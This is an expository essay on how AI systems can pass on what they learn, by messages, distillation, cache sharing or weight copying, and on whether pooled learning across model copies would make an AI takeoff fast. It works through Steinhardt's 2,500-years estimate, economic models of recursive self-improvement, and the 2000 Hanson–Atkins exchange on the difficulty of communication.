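# Knowledge transfer between AI systems and the case for fast takeoff

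## What it means for one AI system to pass on what it has learned

Knowledge transfer between AI systems is any process by which one system gains a fact, a skill, or a way of building better systems that another system learned first. Some of it works as it does between people, through words and examples. An engineer can also copy the file that stores everything a program has learned and run the copy on another machine, which is not possible with a brain. It is less clear whether AI systems can transfer parts of what they know just as easily, and the answer bears on an old dispute about how quickly AI might move from human-level ability to far beyond it.

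The rise from roughly human-level to far superhuman AI is called takeoff. A fast takeoff is too quick for much response. Under the strictest definitions it takes minutes to days, and under many others it takes months or less. In a local takeoff, a single project pulls far ahead of all others, whatever the speed. A laboratory that built an unassailable lead over twenty years would have had a local but slow takeoff. If a hundred companies all reached superhuman AI in the same three months, the takeoff would be fast but not local.

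Recursive self-improvement means AI systems improving AI systems, which then make further improvements. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) describes the full form as the point at which AI can repeatedly help build more powerful successors with minimal human guidance. By that account, the industry had not reached this point as of August 2026, because people still selected the research goals, validated the results and oversaw the computing infrastructure. Each cycle of improvement includes transferring what one system has learned to the next, and cycles can run at very different speeds. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a mathematical study published by the research organisation Forethought, highlights the generation time, which is how long one cycle takes. In its models, capability approaches infinity at a finite date only if the generation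 time shrinks rapidly towards zero, but growth can be faster than exponential even without that.

### Weights, activations and the KV cache

The running example here is Qwen3-8B, a real language model with about 8 billion weights, developed by the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba. The team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives the model's dimensions. In this hypothetical case, a ferry port runs it at an enquiry desk, and a clerk types in, "The night ferry now leaves from pier 7."

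The model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. Qwen3's list has 151,669 entries, and the clerk's sentence is about ten tokens long.

Weights are the numbers in a neural network that store what it has learned. They begin as random values, as *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) explains, and training adjusts them so that the network predicts more accurately. What Qwen3-8B has learned about English grammar, ferries and piers in general is stored somewhere in its 8 billion weights, and the clerk's sentence changes none of them.

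Activations are the temporary numbers the network computes while processing a particular input. Qwen3-8B turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the list through 36 layers, each of which also draws on the earlier tokens. By the middle layers, the numbers for "7" can therefore reflect that the 7 refers to a pier and that a ferry leaves from it. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of methods that let language models exchange these numbers, uses "hidden state" for the output of a complete layer and "activation" for any intermediate result.

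The activations include a key and a value for each token in each layer. When the model processes a later token, it compares that token with the earlier keys to find which tokens are relevant, then uses their values. It stores the keys and values in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again, and it uses this cache to refer back to text it has already read. When a passenger asks where to board the night ferry, the model uses the cache to answer. If the port clears the cache and keeps no record of the sentence that gave the boarding place, the model can't give the next passenger a useful answer.

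However, a fact can leave traces in the cache entries for later text, so the cache is not a tidy list of facts. In *Positions Are Not Facts*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three models chains of linked facts followed by updates, keeping the weights fixed throughout, and then blocked access to the outdated records. The models could still answer many questions about the facts before the update. When the researchers recomputed the later part of the cache with the old records hidden, accuracy on those questions fell by a further 20 to 41 percentage points, because the original later entries had kept traces of the blocked records. A sentence about pier 7 would likewise affect the cached numbers for the text that followed it.

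### Four routes

Now suppose that a second model, at the ticket office, needs something that the model at the enquiry desk has.

The simplest way is for one model to send text or other data to another. The first model writes "night ferry: pier 7" and the second reads it. The second model's weights don't change, and the fact is stored in its KV cache just as if a person had typed it. This works between any two systems that share a language, and people can check the message. It also takes time, because the sender has to produce the message token by token and the receiver has to process it.

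A developer can instead train one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. This is called distillation, and it changes the student's weights. The outputs may be ordinary text or the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next token. Distillation differs from sending a message in how people use the output. A page about ferry delays is a message if the receiving model consults it while working, and training material if a developer adjusts the model's weights on it. The Qwen team trained on model outputs on a large scale, using earlier Qwen models to write textbooks, question-and-answer sets and code for Qwen3's training text, then distilling its smaller Qwen3 models from larger ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes distillation as cheap and efficient, but notes that it needs an existing teacher and so cannot by itself push the most capable models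 further.

The third route passes internal states, meaning activations or the KV cache. An engineer loads the first model's cache for the clerk's sentence into the second model, which continues as though it had processed the sentence itself. *Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) does this between different models by training a small network to translate one model's cache into a form the other can use, while both models' weights stay frozen. This route transfers only one model's processing of one input, and the receiver keeps no skill from it once that input is gone. How well a model can use another model's cache has to be tested experimentally.

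The remaining route is to transfer weights. Copying all of them produces a second system with everything the first had learned by then. Merging combines the weights of two or more models into one model without full retraining. Direct transfer refers to passing on either weights or internal states, since neither is text or other data made for a reader. Developers could use several of these routes for pooled learning, in which many copies learn from different experience and one model ends up with what they all learned.

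### Copies, related models and independently trained models

How much a route can achieve depends on what the sender and the receiver have in common.

A copy is a second running instance of a model, with exactly the same weights. If the ticket office runs a copy of the enquiry desk's model, each can use the other's cache without translation. The copy could also have computed practically the same cache from the same sentence, so sending the cache saves some computation but adds no information beyond what is in the sentence.

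Related models are models that have been further trained from the same starting model. The port might train its copy of Qwen3-8B on ten years of sailing records, while a museum trains another copy on its catalogue. The two copies now have different weights, but both sets are revisions of the same original.

Independently trained models start from different random weights, even if they share a design. Two such models may both encode what a pier is, but in quite different places, so there is no reason to expect a weight in one to serve the same function as the weight at the same position in the other.

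Research on cache sharing divides along similar lines. Khare (2026), in *Think Before You Speak*, separates earlier systems that reuse a cache among identical copies, a system that shares it among variants of one base model, and methods for models that differ in size or design. Khare's own experiments pair Qwen3-8B with the smaller Qwen3-4B, whose caches have the same shape, so one can directly replace the other. Despite the matching shape, the two models have different numbers of weights and count here as independently trained. They are independent only in a loose sense, because the Qwen team trained the whole family on the same body of text and distilled the smaller members from larger ones. Evidence from such a pair may not apply to models from two rival companies.

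### Facts, skills and designs

The pier number is a fact, and ten tokens are enough to pass it on. Suppose that the port's training on sailing records has also made its model good at predicting which departures will be late. This skill is spread across weights that also serve other purposes, and no sentence in the records states it. The model could write down some rules of thumb, which might help a reader, but the rest would have to be transferred as weights or as many worked examples for a student to train on. The cache would carry only what the model had computed about the particular sailing it was processing.

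A new algorithm or design, such as a better way of training or a better arrangement of layers, can fit in a few pages of text or code. The receiver is a development team, or perhaps one day an AI system in that role, which has to use computing power to train a new model before the idea is of any benefit. Better methods are a large source of progress. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites projections that training methods will use computing power two to six times more efficiently each year. An argument for fast takeoff based on AI systems finding better designs therefore doesn't depend on high-bandwidth channels between machines, as one based on AI systems sharing skills does.

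### How much each channel can hold

Claims about machine communication often start from size, which is simple to calculate. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options. A token chosen from a vocabulary of V entries carries at most log₂ V bits, or about 17 bits when V is 150,000. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) gives the standard formula for the size of the KV cache. The size per token is 2 (for a key and a value) times the number of layers, the number of key-value heads per layer, the count of numbers in each key or value, and the size of each number. A key-value head is one of several parallel sets of keys and values within a layer. Qwen3-8B has eight heads per layer, with 128 numbers in each key or value. The table uses 16 bits for every stored number.

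| What passes | Arithmetic | Raw size |
|---|---|---|
| One token of text, Qwen3 vocabulary | log₂ 151,669 | about 17.2 bits |
| One hidden state of 2,560 numbers | 2,560 × 16 | 40,960 bits |
| KV cache of Qwen3-8B, per token | 2 × 36 × 8 × 128 × 16 | 1,179,648 bits (about 147 kilobytes) |
| Full list of next-token probabilities, per token | 151,669 × 16 | about 2.4 million bits |
| All weights of an 8-billion-parameter model | 8,000,000,000 × 16 | 128 billion bits (16 gigabytes) |

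The hidden-state figure comes from *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (2025), which compares it with a token of about 15 bits and reports that the hidden state has roughly 2,700 times the bandwidth. For the KV cache of Qwen3-8B, the ratio is nearly 70,000.

All of these figures are upper limits on what a channel could carry, and they do not measure the knowledge that a receiver gains. The clerk's ten tokens hold at most 172 bits. Their cache takes up almost 12 million bits, but the model computed all of it from those tokens and from weights that any copy already has, so a copy learns at most 172 bits' worth from it. At 131,072 tokens, about the longest input that Qwen3-8B accepts, the cache fills 19.3 gigabytes. That is more than the model's weights take up, though the model has clearly not learned more from one long document than from all its training.

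Text can sometimes carry more data than a model's weights. Qwen3's training text contained about 36 trillion tokens, or at most about 77 terabytes, which is nearly 5,000 times the size of the 8-billion-parameter model trained on it. Each token carries little information and text is slow to produce, but a developer with enough text can supply as much information as a model can hold.

Successful transfer also depends on both the sender and the recipient. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) names three conditions: the form of the message must preserve the information needed, the sender must pick out the relevant part, and the recipient must use it correctly. Text is also far less compact than it could be in theory. In *Agent Memory as Rate-Limited Filtering* (2026), the theoretical minimum for a memory task was 110 to 281 bits, which would fit into 7 to 17 tokens. The most compact natural-language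 wording that the model could read reliably took about 20 tokens for each item in the record.

Sending internal states instead of text avoids the limit on how much information tokens can carry, but the message's usefulness still depends on the receiver. *StateBridge* (2026) puts the ceiling for a 64-token message at about 1,101 bits, and says the effective capacity of a continuous message depends on numerical precision and the receiver's ability to interpret it. Zhang and Emu (2026), in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, tested this by swapping messages. When they passed internal states to a receiver working on competition mathematics problems, accuracy with Qwen3-4B rose by 15 percentage points over no message. When they substituted a message the sender had produced for a different problem, accuracy still rose by 8.33 points, so more than half of the improvement did not depend on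 what the sender had worked out about the problem being solved.

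## Why pooled learning is said to make takeoff fast

The argument from pooled learning requires that models can combine whole skills, which is much more than passing one useful message between them. A person who wants to be both a surgeon and a shipwright has to train for one and then the other. If the argument is right, two copies of a model could train for both at the same time, and a single model could end up with both skills.

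### The argument in five steps

1. Developers can copy a trained model exactly, at a tiny fraction of what it cost to train.
2. The copies can learn different things at the same time.
3. Developers can combine what the copies have learned in one model.
4. The combined model does better AI research than the model it came from.
5. AI progress therefore accelerates, since developers can copy the better model in turn and repeat the process.

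Step 1 needs only copying, which is already a form of direct transfer. Step 2 needs copies, computing power, varied experience and a way for models to keep learning after release.

Step 3 is harder because copying weights spreads what one copy has learned without combining it with what another has learned. Suppose the copy at the ferry port has learned to predict late departures, while the copy at the museum has learned the catalogue. If an engineer overwrites the museum's weights with the port's, the museum's model will be able to predict late departures but will lose what it learned about the catalogue. Robin Hanson's objection from 2000, that communication is hard for any learner, applies to this step.

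Developers could try to combine the lessons by merging the two sets of weights, or by averaging each copy's updates to one shared set of weights. They could also collect text records from the port and the museum, train one model on all of them and copy that model back out. This last method moves only the records and the finished model's weights, with no direct transfer between the copies that did the learning. A slower version of the argument therefore still holds even if nobody finds a good way to merge models that have learned different things.

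Steps 4 and 5 need no further transfer between copies. A model that has learned from a million enquiry desks may know a lot about passengers without having learned anything new about training neural networks. And a better AI researcher makes progress accelerate only if the researcher improves at least as fast as the remaining problems get harder.

### The main versions

The idea is older than today's language models. Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* surveys the advantages that digital minds might have over people and groups four of them under cooperation: copyability, perfect cooperation, improved communication and the transfer of skills. Sotala lists copyability separately from the transfer of skills, just as steps 1 and 3 are separate above.

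In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a billion copies of one program synchronising their databases at intervals, so that every copy gains whatever any of them learned in the past hour. He also noted that machines can swap memories directly only if they store them in a standard format, so not every pair of machines could do this.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superhuman AI, put the point more loosely in a 2021 exchange with the researcher Richard Ngo. He compared AI scaling to human communication, "but squared". The phrase shows how large he thought the advantage was, but it doesn't identify a mechanism.

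Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, described how copies of a model can pool what they learn by sharing gradients. A gradient is a list of numbers, one for each weight, that shows how to change the weights to reduce the model's error on a given example. If many copies start with the same weights and work on different examples, a central computer can average their gradients and apply the result to every copy. In 2023 Hinton compared this to 10,000 people who all immediately know whatever any one of them has learned.

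In this scheme, the copies always have the same weights. Each copy computes a change to those weights, and it makes sense to average the changes because the number at a given position has the same role in every copy. If the copies instead updated themselves separately for a month, they would become related but different models, and experiments would be needed to find out whether they could still be combined.

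Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, credited the argument to Hinton and put numbers on it in *What will GPT-2030 look like* (2023). His "GPT2030" is a hypothetical system with the abilities he projected for large language models in 2030. He described a chatbot that learns from each of millions of users, sends gradient updates to a central server and receives the average back. A million simultaneous hour-long conversations contain a million hours of experience, or 114 years. Scaled up to a full day, this became his best-known figure, 2,500 human-equivalent years of learning.

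The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's version doesn't need step 4. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, by Zvi Mowshowitz (TheZvi), quotes him as saying that there might be a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" even with no further progress in algorithms. Continual learning means that a model keeps learning while it works, as people do. Once models could do this, Patel reasons, copies would take jobs throughout the economy and one system would accumulate the experience of all of them. His *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes billions of human-like intelligences that can "copy and merge all their learnings". The explosion would come from breadth of experience, without any AI having to redesign another.

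Mowshowitz disagreed about how much depends on continual learning. He thought that even if models lacked it and stayed at roughly their current level, they would transform the economy, because people would build around what the models could do.

### What has happened to the forecasts

Bostrom and Sotala described possibilities without dates, but Steinhardt and Patel can be checked, at least in part.

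Several of Steinhardt's forecasts about ability came true early. He quoted a median forecast of 2028 for an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. His rough guess was that GPT2030 would run for several human-equivalent days before needing a reset or outside feedback. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) cites Anthropic's April 2026 report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, which beat human researchers on tasks with a 40-hour time horizon. The paper also notes that recent models do well on optimisation problems but still fail most complex debugging problems, so the comparison holds only for some kinds of work.

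There is much less to report about pooled learning. Steinhardt's date is still more than three years away, but he estimated that GPT-4 could already have done 125 years of learning a day in 2023, which would add up to more than 45,000 years in twelve months. Evidently, having enough computing power has not been sufficient for models to learn from users in this way. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues still classed efficient learning algorithms that update a model's weights during deployment as something that future AI research might discover.

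Patel has bet on 2028 for capable computer-use agents, and in December 2025 he expected billions of merging intelligences "in the next decade or two". Neither date has arrived, so neither forecast has failed. In August 2026, *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (Patel, 2026) still described models that accumulate experience from session to session as a coming change.

### 2,500 years of learning in one day

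Steinhardt calculated his figure by supposing that a million copies each learn for one day at human speed. Together they accumulate a million days of learning, or 2,740 years, which he rounded down to 2,500. To show that a million copies were feasible, he made two separate estimates.

Steinhardt's estimate of how many copies of a model could run at once starts from the computing power used to train it, because the developer still has those machines when training ends. GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ arithmetic operations to train and needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ to process one token, so the computation used in training could process about 900 billion tokens. Steinhardt assumed that people think at 380 words, or about 500 tokens, a minute. At that rate, 900 billion tokens is about 3,400 years of thinking. For 2030, he projected about 33,000 times as much training computation. Larger models need more computation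 per token, so the number of years grows only with the square root of training computation, or about 180-fold. After correcting for GPT-3's inefficient size and allowing for a shortage of training data, he settled on 1.8 million years. If the training run lasts 1.2 years, the same machines could run 1.5 million copies at human speed.

His estimate of 1.8 million years had a range of 400,000 to 10 million, which covers only the middle half of the outcomes he considered likely. The table shows how the daily figure changes with the assumptions.

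| Assumption | Copies | Years of learning per day |
|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's round number | 1,000,000 | 2,740 (he gives 2,500) |
| His central estimate from computing power | 1,500,000 | about 4,110 |
| Low end of his range | 333,000 | about 910 |
| High end of his range | 8.3 million | about 22,800 |
| Central estimate, if every copy also trains on every token | 500,000 | about 1,370 |

The last row follows from Steinhardt's statement, in his appendix, that computing a gradient takes about twice as much computing power as processing a token in the ordinary way. A copy that learns from a token therefore uses three times as much as one that only reads or writes it, so machines that can run 1.5 million working copies can support only half a million that learn from everything they process. The developer could make up the difference with more hardware, and Steinhardt thought an organisation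 might increase its number of copies another tenfold if it had strong reasons to.

Steinhardt bases his second estimate on the number of users. ChatGPT had 13 million daily active users in January 2023. If each received a few minutes' worth of text, the model produced about 50,000 person-days of text every day. Steinhardt thought it plausible that a future system would have 20 times as many users, which gives a million person-days a day. But this counts only the text the model writes, and a model learns little from writing an answer it could already produce. The new information is in users' replies and in whether the advice worked, and Steinhardt didn't estimate how much of that there would be.

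Steinhardt's measure of learning also counts only how much material a model is exposed to, and current models gain far less skill per token than people do. A learner-day in this calculation is 24 hours at 500 tokens a minute, or 720,000 tokens. Qwen3's 36 trillion tokens of training text therefore equal 50 million learner-days. By this measure, Qwen3-8B has already had about 137,000 years of learning, but it plainly doesn't know what a person would know after studying for that long.

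Steinhardt considered whether learning in parallel is wasteful. Developers train on batches, groups of examples whose gradients they average before each change to the weights. Up to a critical batch size, doubling the batch helps nearly as much as making twice as many changes. Beyond that size, the extra examples barely change the average. Steinhardt pointed out that batches in the millions are routine, and concluded that extreme parallel learning should waste little.

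That is reasonable for a training run, but a million working copies would produce over 8 million tokens a second. If a batch holds a few million tokens, the copies would have to pool their gradients about once or twice a second to stay within the usual range. The developer could instead store the day's records and train on them overnight in small batches. That would be much easier, but copies would have to wait until the next day to benefit from what others had learned.

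Finally, a million learners who each study for one day are not equivalent to one learner who studies for 2,500 years. A student who took the first French lesson a million times would still not have learned what the second lesson teaches. *How much is 1.8 million years of work*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts Steinhardt's assumptions for the sake of argument and considers how much learning 2,500 years amounts to, which depends heavily on how much of it is repeated.

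### What parallel effort is worth

Economists have a standard way to represent this repetition when they study research. Cunningham and colleagues use a version that goes back to the economist Charles Jones in 1995:

Ȧ = N^λ × A^(1−β)

Here A is the level of technology, Ȧ is how fast it improves, and N is the number of researchers working in parallel. The exponent β represents how discoveries become harder as the easy ones run out. The exponent λ represents how progress changes when more people work at once. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, some of the added effort duplicates work others are already doing.

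Steinhardt's 2,500 years equal 912,500 learner-days. If we treat the learners as researchers and assume that progress is proportional to N^λ, where N is the number of researchers, the value of that one day depends very strongly on λ.

| λ | Equivalent days for a single learner | Equivalent years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 912,500 | 2,500 |
| 0.8 | about 58,600 | about 161 |
| 0.5 | about 955 | about 2.6 |
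| 0.3 | about 61 | about two months |

These values of λ are illustrations. Nobody has measured λ for a million copies of a language model learning on the job, and the relation describes research, which may differ from learning a trade. Still, changing λ alone can reduce the headline number by a factor of nearly a thousand, even with the same number of copies reading at the same speed.

Even with λ at 0.5, 912,500 copies would learn as much in a day as one learner does in 2.6 years, which is 955 times as fast. The relevant comparison for takeoff is with a whole field, though, since people also work in parallel. Under the same exponent, the copies would make progress about 30 times as fast as a field of 1,000 people.

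Copies that know what the others have tried can avoid repeating it, so better transfer should bring λ closer to 1. But copies with the same weights tend to have the same ideas. Given the same problem, a million of them may make the same first guess, while a thousand people with different educations would not. Constant pooling could make this worse by removing whatever differences the copies had acquired. The variety of the work also matters. In a job where almost every case is routine, the millionth copy adds almost nothing, but in medicine or research it might still see a case that no other copy has seen.

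### What recent models of self-improvement assume

Several groups have built mathematical models of recursive self-improvement. Most of these models treat AI systems as additional researchers, but they largely leave out how the researchers learn from one another.

Cunningham and colleagues, a group of nine economists, ask when progress would keep accelerating without any growth in human staff or computing power. They use elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1 per cent. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is that three of these, multiplied together, exceed 1:

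- the return to research, or how much algorithms improve when research effort increases
- the response of research effort to AI capabilities
- the response of AI capabilities to better algorithms

They use 1 for the return to research, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They use 6.5 for the response of capabilities to algorithms, based on data from the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organisation Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. The remaining term must then exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each one-point rise in the index would have to increase research effort by more than about 15 per cent.

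Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the real figure has been no more than about 9 per cent a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' answer was very likely too high. They also think the effect of each point is growing. Two of them work at METR, an AI evaluation organisation. In its note *Economics of recursive self-improvement* (2026), these two call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

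The number of effective AI researchers in their model is N = K × C^γ, where K is the computing power available for running AI systems, C is how capable the systems are, and γ (gamma) sets how much capability counts relative to the number of systems. The formula has no separate term for transfer between copies, so a thousand copies give the same N whether they share everything they learn or nothing. Any benefit from sharing could appear only indirectly, in the measured capabilities or in the return to research.

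In the Jones relation, the return to research is λ divided by β, and sharing could raise it by raising λ. A return of 1 is compatible with λ and β both being 1 or both being 0.5, and the two cases can't be distinguished from the historical data. Suppose both are 0.5 and better sharing between copies raises λ to 0.6. The return to research becomes 1.2, and the threshold falls from about 15 per cent to about 13. If sharing instead gave every copy a one-time doubling in productivity, progress would speed up but the threshold wouldn't change. So the claim that pooled learning makes takeoff faster is easier to defend than the claim that it makes takeoff self-sustaining.

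Cunningham and colleagues come closer to Patel's argument when they add economic feedback, in which better AI raises output, output generates more data, and the data improves AI further. These loops are the part of their model that most resembles learning from deployment, but they leave them out of their main calibration, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect the loops to work more slowly. They do not estimate the loops' strength, which would require five more elasticities, including the response of capabilities to data.

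METR tested whether AI systems keep finding improvements when they are allowed to spend more. It had agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after they had spent a few thousand dollars per run. Returns on spending on human labour diminished much more slowly. The agents' curve comes from a single run, so it is weak evidence about how well many agents would do in parallel, but it gives some reason to doubt that adding more equally capable agents would be enough to sustain progress.

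Epoch AI's work matters here mainly as a source of measurements. Cunningham and colleagues use its figures for staff, chips and the relation between computing power and capability, but none of these measures what one AI system gains from another. One Epoch estimate does matter for step 5. Josh You estimated that about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went on experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. Sharing knowledge doesn't create more chips, so if experiments are what holds research back, well-informed copies will still have to wait for them, although they could at least avoid running the same experiment twice.

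Forethought's models put more weight on software progress. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) has four main parameters: the initial speed-up from AI researchers, the returns to software research, the distance to the limits of software, and the diminishing returns to parallel labour. The last accounts for duplication, but transfer between AI systems isn't one of the four.

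*Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (Forethought, 2026) discusses transfer more directly. Suppose an AI system invents a training technique as important as the Transformer, the design behind current language models. It could write a paper about the technique and add it to the next model's training data. Forethought thinks this would help less than one might expect, because today's models learned about the Transformer from millions of tutorials, forum answers and programs that use it, rather than from the original paper. AI systems would have to write a similarly large and varied body of material about each new invention until they could learn from less.

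This objection to easy transfer comes from people who expect rapid progress anyway. Forethought calls the extra burden a "paradigm tax" and expects it to slow the early stages without stopping the acceleration. It would be surprised if all the data problems it considers made a software intelligence explosion take more than twice as long. It is more worried about the possibility that many improvements in algorithms work only when developers also increase computing power. If so, the returns to software research could be half as large as past trends suggest, which might prevent an explosion altogether.

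One recent model does include transfer, though between organisations and not between copies. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, defines a reproduction number like the one that epidemiologists use for diseases:

R = χa ÷ σ

In this formula, a is how much a gain in AI capability raises later research productivity, χ (chi) is the fraction of that benefit that survives development and testing, and σ (sigma) is how quickly research becomes harder. A small improvement leads to larger improvements in later cycles if R is above 1, but its effect dies away if R is below 1.

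Burtsev then connects several research organisations so that each benefits from the others' advances. Two laboratories that each have a reproduction number of 0.7 could not sustain an acceleration alone. If each also passes on gains to the other with a strength of 0.4, their combined reproduction number is 1.1, which is enough to sustain one. The same mathematics could describe groups of copies inside one company, although Burtsev doesn't apply it to them.

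The timing of transfer also matters in his model. However much effort a laboratory adds, a small gain can grow by at most a factor of R in each development cycle. If R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the gain can grow by at most 50 per cent in that time. More copies can bring growth closer to this limit but can't raise it. Pooled learning could raise it by shortening the cycle, for example if a model were updated every night with what its copies had learned that day, so that its developers no longer had to wait for a successor. The updates would have to improve the model's work on building AI to have this effect.

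### Learning that has to wait for the world

Another reply to the pooled-learning argument is that, even with perfect sharing, AI systems become good at real problems by working on them, and they have to wait for the results. Ferries run on timetables, patients take weeks to recover, and a new product has to reach customers before anyone knows whether they like it. If learning the lesson is the slow part, sharing it instantly won't save much time.

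The strength of this reply depends on what has to be learned. Suppose one kind of storm damage occurs at any one port about once in a thousand years. A model with copies at a million ports would encounter it about a thousand times a year, and pooled learning could prepare every copy to handle it. Sharing therefore gives the copies a huge advantage over any individual in learning about rare events. But testing a new winter timetable, changing it in light of the results and testing it again takes at least two winters. Copies at a million ports can test a million timetables in the first winter, but they can't apply the results until the second.

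Steinhardt listed the cost of experiments among the main obstacles to using a large digital workforce. He expected the greatest effects where AI systems could collect data quickly or check their work automatically, with mathematics as the clearest example. Ordinary jobs, as Patel describes them, are very different. He stresses that they require judgement and context that people pick up at work, and that even one person's tasks differ from day to day. This makes pooled learning more valuable if it works, but it also means that much of the necessary experience doesn't exist until somebody does the job.

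Forethought answers that AI systems may need far less experience. It expects AI researchers working inside data centres to find learning algorithms that are at least as efficient as the human brain and that transfer to practical work. AlphaZero, for example, is a single learning algorithm that mastered both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess plays Go badly. If AI could learn from experience as efficiently as people do, 1,000 people in each occupation could record their screens and wear cameras, and within four months they would supply about 300 years of experience in that occupation. Steinhardt's million copies would accumulate more than that in three hours. Forethought considers the smaller amount sufficient because it assumes that each year of experience teaches the model at least as much as it would teach a person.

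Forethought still expects some delays. Skills specific to one job would take longer to learn, because the AI would have to shadow the person who does that job. Many companies would also refuse to hand over their data, and sellers of business AI currently promise that "we will never train on your data". Companies might agree if the lessons from their data stayed in their own private model, but the AI would then learn more slowly than if it could pool data across firms. Even so, Forethought guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

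## The objection that communication is hard for any learner

In October 2000, members of the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people interested in how technology might transform human life, debated whether AI could become far superhuman almost overnight. The idea that machines would share knowledge easily was already familiar. Arun Tripathi's digest of a *Time* article from that June included a prediction that computer models of the brain would learn faster than people because they could "easily share information with other computers". The objection to pooled learning arose in a short exchange on the list between two sceptics, Robin Hanson and Samantha Atkins.

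### The exchange between Hanson and Atkins

In *Re: Intelligence increase*, dated 3 October, Hanson (2000), then an assistant professor of economics at George Mason University, estimated how quickly intelligence might grow. He compared the Flynn effect, the rise in IQ scores over the twentieth century, with the growth of population and of world output, his two measures of humanity's total computing power. He calculated that if computers came to supply most of that power and it doubled every two years, IQ would double every 1.4 or every 4 years, depending on the measure. That would be dramatic, but much slower than an overnight takeoff. He also expected the breakthroughs to come from all over the world, not from one small laboratory.

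Six days later Hanson complained that nobody had thought his position worth arguing against. He found it striking that people expected AIs to resemble humans in many ways, including being conscious, but to learn very differently. He thought the speed and nature of their learning would not differ much from ours. AIs might redesign their hardware and low-level code, but he didn't expect big gains from this after the easy improvements.

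That night, Samantha Atkins (2000) applied his doubt to the assumption that AIs could share what they learned almost fully and at once. If an AI works like a neural network, she wrote, learning a subject means forming a huge number of connections intertwined with everything else it knows. Extracting that knowledge cleanly might be no easier than it is for a person. Even if this worked, she doubted that the recipient would gain the same depth of knowledge, and the recipient would still have to integrate it. She thought this might be a reason not to build general knowledge on such networks.

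Atkins first made the argument from entanglement as a criticism of one kind of design. The next morning Hanson generalised it, saying he suspected that she was describing "mainly the intrinsic difficulty of communication, which any architecture will have to deal with". He added that human brains had probably evolved to deal with other people, so nobody could assume that they were bad at communicating because they had evolved for something else. He thought the best hope for easy sharing was symbolic AI such as Cyc, a project to write common-sense knowledge as logical statements, because its representations are close to human language.

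Atkins replied that Hanson had missed her point, which was about how brains store knowledge rather than communication itself. Storing knowledge as associations, she argued, bundles each lesson with everything associated with it. Hanson answered that this was the difficulty he meant. All learning depends on context, he wrote, and people need substantial mental effort to strip out the personal context before they can tell others what they have learned. Atkins was in effect proposing that some other architecture would strip out more of the context while it learned.

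Atkins conceded the point and now wondered whether any architecture could avoid the problem, since taking in knowledge seems to require blending it with what one already believes. She thought minds built on a large shared body of knowledge could exchange new ideas easily but would be less likely to re-examine them or use them in new ways. Hanson agreed that this tension was fundamental and gave the example of academics, who invest heavily in common knowledge and a common language. He thought an individual academic seemed less inventive than a random person, but that academics as a group learned faster.

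### Which parts of the objection hold

Hanson made his case over several emails and never set it out formally. It can be reconstructed as four premises and a conclusion:

1. A learner stores each lesson in a form that depends on the rest of what it knows.
2. To pass on a lesson, the learner must first separate it from that context.
3. The separation takes effort and loses part of the lesson, and the recipient needs more effort to fit it in with what it already knows.
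4. This is true of every architecture, and developers are unlikely to find one soon that does much better than the human brain.
5. AI systems will therefore not share what they learn much faster or more completely than people do.

The premise about storage is largely right for neural networks. The port's model predicts late departures with weights that also serve other purposes, and Zhou, Zhou and colleagues found that a fact leaves traces even in the cache entries for later text. But the premise goes too far in covering "all learning", because a database can hold the night ferry's boarding place in a row that an engineer can copy on its own. The row still needs some context, since "pier 7" is useful only to a reader who knows which port it refers to. In a 2009 talk, *Universal Semantic Communication*, the computer scientist Madhu Sudan described moving a presentation to a new laptop, where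 it no longer displayed properly although every bit had arrived intact.

The second premise is false because a model can be copied exactly. When an engineer copies a whole model, the new instance receives the skill together with everything the skill depends on, so nobody has to work out which of the 8 billion weights matter for predicting late departures. Neither Hanson nor Atkins considered exact copying in these emails. They pictured one mind trying to tell something to another mind with a separate history, as is always the case when people communicate.

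Copying doesn't help when the recipient has its own knowledge to keep, as the museum's model does. An engineer could subtract the original Qwen3-8B weights from the port's weights to find exactly what the port's training changed, then add those changes to the museum's weights. But training fitted the changes to the port's other weights, so in the museum's model they might work well or might interfere with the catalogue. Only experiments on merging can settle how often each happens. The subtraction isn't meaningful for two independently trained models, because their weights don't correspond.

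Training the museum's model on the port's sailing records also avoids the separation. The records don't depend on how the port's model stores anything, so the museum's model can form the skill in its own context. It has to repeat the learning, which takes computing power, but it can process ten years of records much faster than a person can live through ten years of sailings.

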